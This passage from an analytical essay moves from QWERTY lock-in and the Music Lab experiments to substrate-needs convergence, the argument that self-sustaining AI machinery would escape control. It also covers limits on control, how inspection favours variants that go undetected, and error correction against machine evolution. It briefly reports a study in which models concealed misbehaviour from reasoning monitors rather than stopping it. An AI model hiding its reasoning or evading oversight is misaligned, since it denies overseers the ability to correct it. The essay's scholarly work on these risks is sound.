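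David's explanation centres on touch typing, which typists developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Employers wanted keyboards that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had, so both gained from joining the majority. Manufacturers could also change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

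David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that the market had settled on an inferior keyboard. The experiments found that typists who switched to a keyboard patented by August Dvorak worked fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. Their popular version of the argument, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), criticizes the Navy study, in which fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or by 75 per cent. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent from 29 words a minute. But the study measured the Dvorak group's progress with single tests and the QWERTY group's with averages of four tests. Averaging the QWERTY group's first four tests by itself cut that group's measured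 gain by almost half. The study also did not show that the groups were comparable. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time and reportedly ran this one.

Other evidence is mixed. The history blog Jane Takes On History reports in *Battle of the Keys* (2021) that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested several stories about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and electronic searches, and concluded that the evidence strongly supported David.

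Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism badly weakens the claim that the market stuck with a much worse keyboard, but does less damage to the claim that QWERTY won by chance. If several layouts are about equally good, quality cannot explain which one won, and an early lead is a natural explanation. But if Dvorak's layout had little advantage over QWERTY, we can learn little from its failure about how well QWERTY would resist a much better rival. Liebowitz and Margolis also point to leading products that were replaced, as when the operating system DOS replaced CP/M and Windows replaced DOS.

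### Eight histories of the same market

The typewriter market happened only once, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times. In this experiment, known as the Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

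The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 choosing independently each time. The first time, they showed the songs in random order on a grid. The second time, they listed the songs by popularity, which made the feedback stronger.

Feedback made success more unequal. In both experiments, all eight worlds had a larger gap between popular and unpopular songs than the independent group did. Feedback also made success less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

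Quality still mattered, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

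This seems to support Arthur and David, but the worlds may not have been locked in. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. In the first experiment, the average correlation between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank rose from 0.63 to 0.78. People choosing on quality alone would have produced about 0.79. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for choices based on quality alone. The correlation fell in only one of the 16 worlds.

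Salganik and colleagues had noted that their measure of unpredictability was fairly stable and that more participants would probably not have changed it much. The findings are compatible because their measure compares market shares. Songs can rank in the same order in two worlds while the leading songs are further ahead in one than in the other.

Van de Rijt's condition for lock-in matches the urns. An inferior option can hold its lead only if people choose it at least as often as its current share. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer option A on its merits, and popularity moves their choices halfway from 40 per cent toward A's current share. If A starts with 93 per cent, the next people choose it only 66.5 per cent of the time. Its share falls, which weakens its pull on later people, and it ends at 40 per cent in every history. Earlier experiments on conformity showed influence that was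 too weak in just this way:

| What people judged | Share of earlier choices favouring the option | Share who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Which line matches another in length (a wrong answer) | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person had answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which urn a ball came from (the wrong urn) | 90% | 77% |
| Which of two identical wines is better | 100% | 66% |

Van de Rijt then ran an experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, pieces of music and fictional election candidates. In each pair, the less-liked option started with a false lead of about 93 per cent. In all seven pairs, the lead disappeared and the better-liked option won a majority. In another version, people could choose only between options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. When both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded that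 choice automatically. Under this rule, two of the seven pairs locked in to the less-liked option.

Knowing what others chose is therefore often too weak to cause lock-in unless something also makes the alternatives harder to get or less valuable. Van de Rijt explicitly allows that technologies with increasing returns may still lock in. A song is just as enjoyable if nobody else has downloaded it, but a machine that needs spare parts from other machines becomes less useful when few of its neighbours share its design.

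### Conventions among language models

The value of a name depends entirely on whether others use it, so naming is a better test of this stronger kind of feedback. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied naming with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), each population had 24 agents. In every round, the experimenters paired two agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and nobody rewarded them for agreement across the whole population.

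The populations still settled on shared names. They also showed collective bias: a group could favour a name even when its members showed no such preference on their own. A small bias can grow because agents who happen to succeed with a name are more likely to use it again, which makes it a safer choice for their later partners.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), which tested several newer models, complicates this result. Six models reached a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The researchers kept records of individual interactions for five of them, and in all five, the first twenty interactions all matched on the first name in the list. These agents hardly needed feedback to agree, because they all began with a habit of choosing the first name. Every model that converged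 did so at least twice as fast as the classical naming game, a simple mathematical model that takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

A small group could overturn a convention even after everyone had adopted it. The same researchers took a population of 24 agents that had settled on one name and made six of them always use another. After 162 interactions, the whole population had switched. The six never changed their choice, so mismatches could push other agents toward the new name but could not push the six toward the old one. They made up 25 per cent of the population, about the fraction that can overturn a convention in human groups. Ashery and colleagues had also found that committed minorities could overturn conventions. A convention that withstands agents who respond to rewards may therefore still be overturned by a much smaller group that ignores rewards.

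Flint and colleagues (2025) followed up the original work in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using two words per game instead of ten names. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. To study large populations, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after any sequence of remembered interactions, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's preference, or create one where the model had been neutral.

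Population size affected whether separate populations settled on the same word. In small populations, chance could lead to either word. Above a certain size, populations that started the same way always reached the same word, even in some cases where the other word would also have been stable. This threshold ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Random events largely cancel out in a large population, as they do in an urn that starts with many balls, so even a slight bias can decide the result.

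These experiments are weaker evidence about other kinds of agents. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable, because the agents can be inconsistent and biased. Critics have also argued that the models may be repeating what they learned from their training data. Ashery and colleagues agree that more work is needed in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

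### Lock-in without agreement

Arthur and David accept that feedback alone can lock in an outcome, even if nobody planned it and the winner is no better than its rivals. But they deny that separate histories must lead to the same outcome, because the feedback that protects one winner could have protected another.

In the earlier example of self-copying machines with two kinds of connector, either kind could take over, depending on the starting mix. If two isolated groups each began with ten machines and a mix close to the tipping point, chance alone could leave them with different connectors.

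The argument is strongest when the options are about equally good and the early population is small. If one connector made copying much faster even when rare, or if each group began with a million machines in the same mix, both groups would probably end up with the same connector. Repeated evolution experiments directly test how often separate histories lead to the same result. Locking in values by design is different because someone chooses the outcome in advance.

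Machines that all used the same locked-in connector could still differ in their energy source, their materials and how much human work they needed. Selection might go on changing everything else about the machines even if a chance event had fixed the connector for good.

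## The argument that self-sustaining machinery converges on its own needs

Under increasing returns, an accident can decide which of several designs wins. Forrest Landry argues that such accidents would not matter in the end for self-sustaining machinery, because different designs would be made of much the same materials and need much the same physical conditions. Selection would therefore push all of them toward creating those conditions. This argument is called substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of.

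Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have written essays explaining the argument to AI safety researchers. It covers only machinery that keeps learning and maintains itself without humans or any other living thing. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of these essays, Petillo concludes that nobody can make such machinery compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only safe course is not to build it. Under the definitions that Ellen edited for *Limits to Control* (2025), such machinery is safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive.

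### From worn parts to changed surroundings

Every physical part eventually fails, so machinery that lasts must replace its parts. If it is self-sufficient, it must also run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make them. With a billion parts that last five years on average, it would make 200 million replacements a year, or 100 billion over 500 years. This step is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the machinery would change, because a factory could make every replacement to the same specification.

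Landry and Ellen therefore add that the parts change. Hardware gets damaged, software learns from its surroundings, and existing parts get connected in new ways. Ellen emphasizes new connections because a part that already does something useful can take on another role without a long series of small mutations. Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats and then reproduces inside the cats that eat them. The parasite is far simpler than a rat, but it redirects abilities the rat already has.

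Machinery that learns will almost certainly change, but later parts are less certain to inherit the changes. Other machines can easily copy learned software, whereas a dent in a motor housing does not appear in the next motor. Only changes that reach later parts can accumulate, so the argument depends mostly on software, designs and factory settings.

Some of these changes will alter the surroundings in ways that produce more parts of the same kind. For example, a scheduling program for a network of factories might, through a quirk in what it has learned, send spare parts first to the computers that run it. Those computers would break down less often, so that version of the program would stay in use longer and spread to more sites. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the program having a goal of surviving.

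If the quirk gets copied, this is ordinary selection, but it favors an effect only if the effect helps whatever causes it more than it helps rivals. Suppose a type of chemical plant gives off a gas that slows the corrosion of all machinery on Earth. Every design's growth rate then rises by the same amount, so the plant's share stays the same. Selection among parts therefore gives no reason to expect a worldwide change just because it would benefit all hardware. Such a change could arise through slower selection among whole feedback loops or as a by-product of many local changes. A by-product could be just as deadly to people, but it would not necessarily benefit the machinery.

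### Selection from outside the machinery

A planner inside the machinery might notice harmful changes and reverse them. In *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, Ellen accepts that an evolutionary algorithm is a slow way for a computer to search for solutions. But Ellen argues that the evolution in question is a physical process that depends on all the effects parts have on their surroundings, not a program running inside the machinery. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen adds that the feedback in this process involves many more signals than any control program does.

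For example, a planner might choose a pump design by comparing flow and energy use. How many of these pumps exist years later also depends on effects the planner never considered, such as whether their leaks corrode the machines that make a rival design. Ellen similarly argues that people designed the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, but that a camera does not clean or heal itself.

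An AI system with harmless plans would avoid instrumental convergence, but its parts could still undergo selection for effects that nobody planned. Selection applies more widely than planning, but that does not make it stronger. A planner can reject a pump design in a day. If one design survives only 1 per cent better than another in each replacement cycle, the ratio of the first to the second takes about 70 cycles to double. Selection through unplanned effects therefore matters most where nobody corrects the result for a long time.

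### Variants that escape detection

Landry and Ellen expect built-in inspection to make things worse in one respect, because it removes the variants that it can detect and leaves the others to spread. Suppose there are 1,000 unwanted machines that each multiply by 1.05 per cycle. Inspectors can recognise 999 of them and remove half of that group every cycle, but they cannot recognise the last one. After ten cycles, the expected numbers are

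recognisable: 999 × (1.05 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 1.6

unrecognisable: 1 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6

The unrecognisable type has gone from 0.1 per cent of the unwanted machines to about half. Inspection still helped a lot, because without it there would have been about 1,630 unwanted machines instead of 3.

AI training provides some evidence for this effect. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also show in a formal model that if inspection is imperfect, only penalties of intermediate strength favour genuine compliance. Weak penalties do not deter misbehaviour, and very strong ones increase the incentive to evade inspection or merely appear to comply.

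But a variant usually has to become common to do much damage, and common things are easier to notice. Inspectors who count pumps can see that one kind now makes up a third of the total, even if they don't know why. The harm could stay hidden if it came from many rare variants, or if it reached people by a route that nobody was measuring.

### What hardware needs

Ellen's main example of conflicting needs is temperature and pressure. The human body runs on continuous chemical reactions that need roughly room temperature. Computer hardware works because its materials mostly do not react at ordinary temperatures, and reshaping them takes extreme heat. Petillo (2024) adds in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that factories make silicon wafers using temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.

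The example is weaker than it seems because hardware that tolerates a wide range of temperatures does not need the whole range. A computer that works anywhere between −40 and 85 °C also works well at 20 °C, which is comfortable for people. Its tolerance removes one reason to keep the planet comfortable for humans but gives no reason to make it uncomfortable. As for manufacturing, chip factories already keep their heat and toxic chemicals inside closed equipment while people work in the same building.

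Ellen concedes that machinery could measure and control temperature and pressure, but is concerned about innumerable subtler conditions that hardware would need and no controller could track. That may be right, but nobody can test the claim until someone names those conditions. Oxygen and moisture would be better examples, since people need both and both corrode metal. Even then, a protective coating benefits only the machine that has it, whereas removing oxygen from the atmosphere would help that machine's rivals just as much.

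The argument also depends on what the machinery is made of. One reader of Ellen's 2025 restatement, *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, was unsure what substrate fully autonomous AI would run on and how far the argument would generalise. Ellen has said that it would apply only to a limited extent, or not at all, to bioengineered creatures doing the same work.

### The estimate of under 500 years

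Landry estimates that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives four reasons why this could happen so much faster than biological evolution, which took about 3.7 billion years to produce humans:

- The machinery could reuse software and infrastructure that already existed, instead of starting from scratch.
- Standard hardware lets code spread without anyone having to move much matter.
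- Factories can make new hardware in days to months, while humans take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth is further from the conditions that machinery needs than from those that living things need, so the machinery would change it more.

The first three are good reasons to expect fast selection, but they do not yield a particular number. If a generation of hardware takes a month, 500 years contain 6,000 generations. A variant that starts at one in a million and grows 1 per cent faster than the rest would make up half the population after about 1,390 generations, or 116 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it would need about 1,150 years. No one can check Landry's estimate this way unless it specifies the size of the advantage. Fast production would also help anyone trying to replace a bad design. The fourth reason could even imply slower selection, because a bigger change to the planet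 may take longer.

Growth alone could produce a similar figure. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose machinery started at the present human rate and used 2 per cent more energy each year, all of it from nuclear fuel. After about 440 years, its waste heat would equal the heat absorbed from the Sun, and the surface would have become too hot for people well before that. This calculation does not involve selection or any special needs of silicon, so a human-run economy growing the same way would overheat the planet on the same schedule.

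Petillo answers that humans would have a reason to stop, because they depend on the living environment and have learned from local collapses what happens when they damage it. Self-sufficient machinery would have no such built-in reason. This is a more convincing ground for concern than the temperature example, because it assumes only that the machinery can do without living things.

### Whether control can keep up

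These premises support the weak claim that selection would put self-sufficient machinery under some pressure toward designs that get more of what they need, if its parts differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. Landry and Ellen make the much stronger claim that this pressure must overcome any attempt to control it, and that the result must be lethal. Petillo treats plausible, likely and proven as separate standards for the argument, and tries only to show that it is plausible.

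Petillo divides the argument into nine steps. The strong claim rests on the fifth, that the machinery would need more control to preserve its original goals than any system could have. Critics and defenders agree that this step is the crucial one.

Control does not have to be perfect to keep an unwanted variant rare. Suppose a variant grows 1.05 times as fast per cycle as the standard design, and inspectors remove a fraction d of its copies in each cycle. The ratio of the variant to the standard design then changes every cycle by a factor of

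1.05 × (1 − d)

This is below 1 if d is more than about 4.8 per cent. Inspectors who catch 10 per cent of the copies in each cycle can keep the variant rare indefinitely. If they catch only 4 per cent, the variant grows from one in a million to half the population in about 1,730 cycles. Anyone defending the strong claim must explain why detection must eventually fall below the threshold for some harmful variant and stay there.

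Petillo expresses the reason as a formula, in which x is the machinery's capability and y is its effect on the world:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

The first term represents the power of the control system, and the second represents how much there is to control. If b is larger than a, the effect is negative for every x above 1 and gets worse as capability grows. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, y is −4 when x is 2 and −900 when x is 10. Swapping the exponents gives +4 and +900. The argument therefore depends on b being larger, an assumption Petillo admits to not having justified. The justification supposedly lies in mathematics that Petillo does not claim to understand.

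Ellen thinks that control falls behind because each added part can interact with many others. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 parts form 1,999,000, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of larger groups grows even faster. But engineers use casings, fuses and standard connectors to limit these interactions. If each part can affect only ten others, doubling the number of parts only doubles the number of interacting pairs.

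Petillo also compares the world to three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny measurement errors grow until long-range prediction fails. Suppose an error starts at one millionth of the safe limit and doubles every hour. It passes the limit after 20 hours. If a controller measures again every five hours and brings the error back to one millionth, the error never exceeds 32 millionths. Control can therefore succeed even when long-range prediction fails, if the controller measures the right thing and acts in time. Ellen doubts both conditions, because an effect may spread beyond reach during the time checking takes, and some effects may never register on any sensor.

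Several mathematical results set limits on control. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one additional bit of disorder from a system. If disturbances add 10 bits of disorder an hour and a controller can remove 4 without measuring anything, it must gather at least 6 bits of information an hour to keep up. The theorem gives the minimum a controller must measure but doesn't establish whether it can measure that much.

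A second limit is that a model simpler than the system it describes must be inaccurate somewhere, as *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves. For a function chosen at random, a much simpler model does about as well as guessing. But engineers do not choose their machines at random, and a model may be accurate about safety even if it is wrong about other things.

The third result Landry relies on is that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property, such as being safe. This doesn't prevent proofs about particular kinds of program. No general method can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop, but a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of steps knows that the program will. Landry replies that learning machinery is effectively arbitrary, because nobody can predict what it will learn. Designers could still restrict what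 the learned parts can do, although that might make the machinery less capable.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, so this conclusion is much weaker than Landry's. People rarely have that kind of control over anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative to a goal, and points out that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component constantly. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without tracking each molecule of air. Landry would need to show that keeping the planet habitable, unlike keeping a room at a set temperature, is a goal that no partial control could achieve.

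### Work toward a proof

Some proponents say that substrate-needs convergence is provable. Landry has formalised the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and specialised language that other researchers find hard to check. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project Ellen leads, acknowledges that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation.

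The project starts from a simplified model that Landry worked out over five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. It represents the AI system and its control system as functions that turn strings of zeros and ones into other strings. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. Changing one digit of a very hashy function's input can change its output in ways that are hard to predict. The researchers want to know when a control function can still keep the AI function's output within a desired set. A negative answer would show only that control fails. They would still have to prove that the machinery would converge on conditions lethal to living things, which they leave for later work.

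*Limits to Control Workshop*, a page by the host organisation HΩ, announced a meeting about such questions at the University of Louisville in June 2025. Its reading list included two papers that were then forthcoming, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. The paper on control limits does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

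The closest published mathematics is Lo and Zhao's model. Each AI instance either spends some of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on copying itself. Occasional failures hit all the instances of a lineage at once, and humans preferentially restore the ones that helped them, so helping works like insurance. Suppose humans always recognise the helpful instances and give them no other reward. Selection then favours a helpful share of

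f = p/c − (1 − p) × h

where p is the chance of a failure per generation, c is the cost of helping as a fraction of an instance's resources, and h is the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to the humans' ability to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the helpful share is 20 per cent if the AI cannot restore itself at all. It reaches zero once the AI is about a fifth as good at this as humans are.

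This strengthens Petillo's point about dependence, since self-sufficient AI gains no advantage from helping people. If the AI population can also grow fast enough on its own, humans may die out. But Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity harms people rather than deriving the harm from the physical needs of hardware.

Their model does not always end in extinction either. In one version, a larger human population is better at restoring AI, which makes helping more worthwhile. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from the same starting point, with failures at different times. In 52 per cent of them, the helpful share rose above the level humans needed within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. The random timing of failures thus led to opposite outcomes, much as chance did in Arthur's market.

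### A single system that sees the problem coming

Much of the debate concerns an AI system that has already taken control of the world and whose goal is to protect humans. Critics of the argument say that such a system would face little selection because it would have no rivals. Defenders reply that anything complex enough to be generally intelligent probably has semi-independent parts, which could compete with one another as cancer cells compete with healthy ones. A person's cancer usually dies with that person and leaves everyone else unharmed, but if a single worldwide system failed in this way, there would be no other system to replace it.

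The comparison with cancer also helps the critics, since the body suppresses most cells that start to become cancerous. A designed system could go further by using parts that cannot copy themselves. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligent system would do better than the human immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity.

The critics add that an aligned system could understand Landry's argument. It could then stop modifying itself, keep some essential tasks in human hands, or move its industry to uninhabited planets. It could also help humanity for 20 years and then shut itself down, well within Landry's 500 years. Landry objects that the critics are assuming the system would stay aligned, which is the point in dispute. Petillo replies that a system already spread across the world might discover the problem too late. If it then tried to shut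 down, the parts hardest to switch off would keep running.

Petillo accepts that shutting down would be easier for a system still confined to a laboratory. He�expects that if one AI system restrained itself, someone else would build one that didn't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about competition between builders, not about a limit on control. The strong claim also becomes narrower if it applies only to machinery that never stops learning and never chooses to depend on people.

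Another objection is that small errors need not add up to a disaster. Engineers keep complicated systems running with few failures by adding backups and safety margins. Defenders of the argument point to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had procedures to prevent such accidents. The accident shows that several small mistakes can get past the controls together. But nobody died, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them.

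Ellen accepts that redundancy can correct individual bits of stored data with high confidence, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software does not constantly change. Ellen does not think this carries over to machinery that keeps learning. A flipped bit is easy to define as an error because there is a correct value to compare it with, but a newly learned behaviour or an unexpected interaction between factories may have no correct version to restore.

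## The argument that exact copying stops evolution

Ellen's doubts about error correction apply to machinery that keeps learning. Simpler machinery would build every new machine from stored instructions that never change. These machines could not pass on new differences, so selection could act only on the designs that existed at the start. No organism copies itself that accurately, but digital machines might.

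### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so it seemed that each generation of machines would have to be simpler than the last. The solution in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), based partly on lectures from 1949, was to give the machine a description of itself on something like a punched tape. The machine has three working parts:

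- A constructor, A, builds any machine from its description, using loose parts from its surroundings.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description.
- A controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.

To reproduce, the machine makes three copies of its description. The constructor uses up one while building a new A, B and C. The controller attaches another to the new machine, and the original machine keeps the third. The constructor follows the description as instructions, but the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress.

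The machine can also have a part D that copying does not need, such as a drill. If the drill gets bent, the next machine still has a straight one, because the constructor works from the description. A fault in A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing. A fault in the description passes to the offspring, but if it affects the plans for A, B or C, the offspring usually cannot reproduce. If it affects the plans for D, the offspring can still reproduce, and all their descendants have the altered drill. Von Neumann called this the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation.

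Von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve to do more complex tasks, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. But his design also suggests that engineers could prevent evolution by concentrating on protecting the machine's description, if that is where heritable errors enter.

### The arithmetic of error correction

Error correction means detecting and repairing copying mistakes by means of redundancy. Suppose the description is a string of zeros and ones, and each machine stores it three times. Each digit in each copy has a one in a million chance, p, of being wrong. The machine compares the three copies and accepts the majority value for each digit. The result is wrong only if at least two copies have an error at the same place, which has a probability of

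3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or about three in a trillion. For comparison, the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005) gives an error rate for bacteria of about one in a billion per letter of DNA, which is more than 300 times higher.

A description of a complicated machine might have a billion digits, and one wrong digit could matter. Further copies soon make even that unlikely:

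| Copies stored | Chance that a given digit is wrong | Descriptions with any wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | Nearly all, with about 1,000 errors each |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | About 1 in 330 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | About 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | About 1 in 29 trillion |

Von Neumann worked through a similar example in the discussion after a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A computer that errs once in 10 billion operations would make about 100 errors in a problem that takes a trillion. Three such computers that compare results after every step would have about one chance in 33 million of failing on the same problem.

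These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A burst of radiation could damage all of them at once, and a mistake in the original design would be in every copy, so voting would not correct it. The part that counts the votes can also fail, a problem that Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed for computers with triple redundancy. If a single vote counter errs once in a billion digits, storing more copies cannot reduce the error rate much below that. Engineers can triplicate the vote counters too, but von Neumann pointed out that every checker needs its own checker and that extra parts introduce more errors.

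Repair also has to continue, because stored information decays unless something maintains it (Gács 1986). Suppose each digit has a one in a million chance of flipping per year. If a machine compares its three copies and repairs them every year, the chance of losing a given digit within 100,000 years is about one in 3 million. If it compares and repairs them only at the end, the chance is about 2 per cent.

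### The error threshold

A design can survive much worse copying than this. In the earlier example, a design that grew by a factor of 1.10 per cycle could survive competition from one that grew by a factor of 1.05 if no more than about 4.5 per cent of its copies were faulty, because the share of perfect copies must exceed the ratio of the two growth factors, 1.05/1.10. The chemist Manfred Eigen developed the general theory for molecules that copied themselves before life began.

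A formula in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) implies that, to preserve a description of N digits, each digit must be copied correctly with a probability above the Nth root of 1.05/1.10. For a billion digits, that allows about 47 errors per trillion. A machine that makes one error per million digits could preserve a description of only about 46,500 digits. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote on each digit would cut the error rate to three per trillion, which is low enough for the full billion. *Random matrices and localization in the quasispecies theory* (2011) explains that the tolerable error rate is inversely proportional to the length of the description.

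Some faulty machines remain even below the threshold. With three stored copies, about 0.3 per cent of new machines have a fault, but faulty machines also reproduce, so they settle at about 7 per cent of the population. The sharp threshold depends on the assumption that all faulty designs do equally badly. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives a case without one, in which each further error reduces fitness a little more.

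When copying is very poor, improving it therefore helps evolution, because selection can then preserve a complicated design and build on it, as accurate DNA copying allows in organisms. Evolution stops only when errors are so rare that almost no useful ones appear in the time available.

### Yudkowsky's case against evolving nanodevices

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that some machines could reach that point. Perry Metzger had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation, and Yudkowsky replies that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough to cause evolution. By the Price equation, the effect of selection depends on how strongly a trait varies together with reproduction, so it is tiny if the trait hardly varies. The effect also cannot accumulate if descendants soon stop resembling their ancestors.

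Corporations do not meet the requirement for inheritance. A spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, partly because much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. By contrast, Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Bankruptcy still removes bad companies, but on this view human design produces most of the survivors' complex features.

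Nanodevices, machines built at the scale of molecules, might lack the variation that evolution requires. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed encrypting the devices' instructions so that changing a single digit would scramble the whole decrypted text. A copying error would then produce nonsense instead of a slightly different machine. Assembly errors would not normally pass to later generations either, because every device would receive the original instructions.

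Even if the instructions are copied exactly, a defect might still be passed on, because a defective robot arm might build other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky calls such defects "prions", after misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and expects them to have little effect on reproduction. In the essay's example, a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a device with a helpful prion every 999.99999 seconds. The ratio of the faster devices to the normal ones would take about 3,200 years to double. But this depends on how much time the prion saves, and if it saved 1 per cent, the ratio would double in little more than a day.

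Yudkowsky also expects nanodevices to run out of material before selection can do much. If each contains a billion atoms, a single device needs fewer than 140 doublings to use up the Earth, far short of 768. Further selection would require devices to die and make room for new ones, but Yudkowsky imagines devices made of diamond, which hardly wear out. This part of the argument does not apply to the machinery Landry describes, whose parts wear out. If they were replaced monthly, 768 generations would take 64 years.

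One reader of the essay objected that a dangerous change could be simple. If a single error disabled the circuit that tells a device to stop copying, its descendants would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped. The number of devices therefore matters as much as the error rate. Even with five stored copies, a trillion devices with billion-digit instructions would produce about 10,000 faulty descriptions per generation that the vote misses. Encryption would make nearly all of them useless. Another reader replied that encryption puts devices at a competitive disadvantage, because they must spend effort on decryption and cannot adapt to new threats.

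### Engineering against evolution

Freitas and Merkle (2004) give the fullest set of design rules in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves. They call evolvability, the capacity to evolve, "an undesirable trait in a manufacturing system". Under their rules, a machine should not combine instructions from two parents or exchange instructions with other kinds of machine. It should calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all its instructions, and stop building or destroy itself if the number is wrong. Designers should also limit what the machines can learn from their surroundings.

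Freitas and Merkle also favour brittle designs, in which almost any small change breaks the machine. Organisms can survive many small changes, because each descends from a long line of ancestors that kept working through small random changes. An engineer can make large jumps between designs, and so can choose one for which no slightly different version works. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who concluded that building a replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal."

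A stronger measure is to keep the instructions out of the machines. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the machines receive their instructions from an outside source and cannot easily replicate without it. The machines therefore hold no description of themselves in which errors could accumulate.

*To evolve or not to evolve*, from a project to build a self-replicating machine for use on the Moon, combines several such measures. Error-correcting codes protect the instructions, the machines' neural networks cannot learn while in use, and the machines cannot transmit to one another. The machines also need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth can stop replication by withholding them. Withholding them would also stop a mutant, unless the mutation removed the need for them.

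These restrictions have drawbacks. Freitas and Merkle expect evolvable hardware to develop new capabilities faster than centrally planned machinery, though they call this a temptation to resist. Machines that cannot learn or change will also need outside help when they encounter an ore or a fault that their designers did not expect.

### Preserving goals

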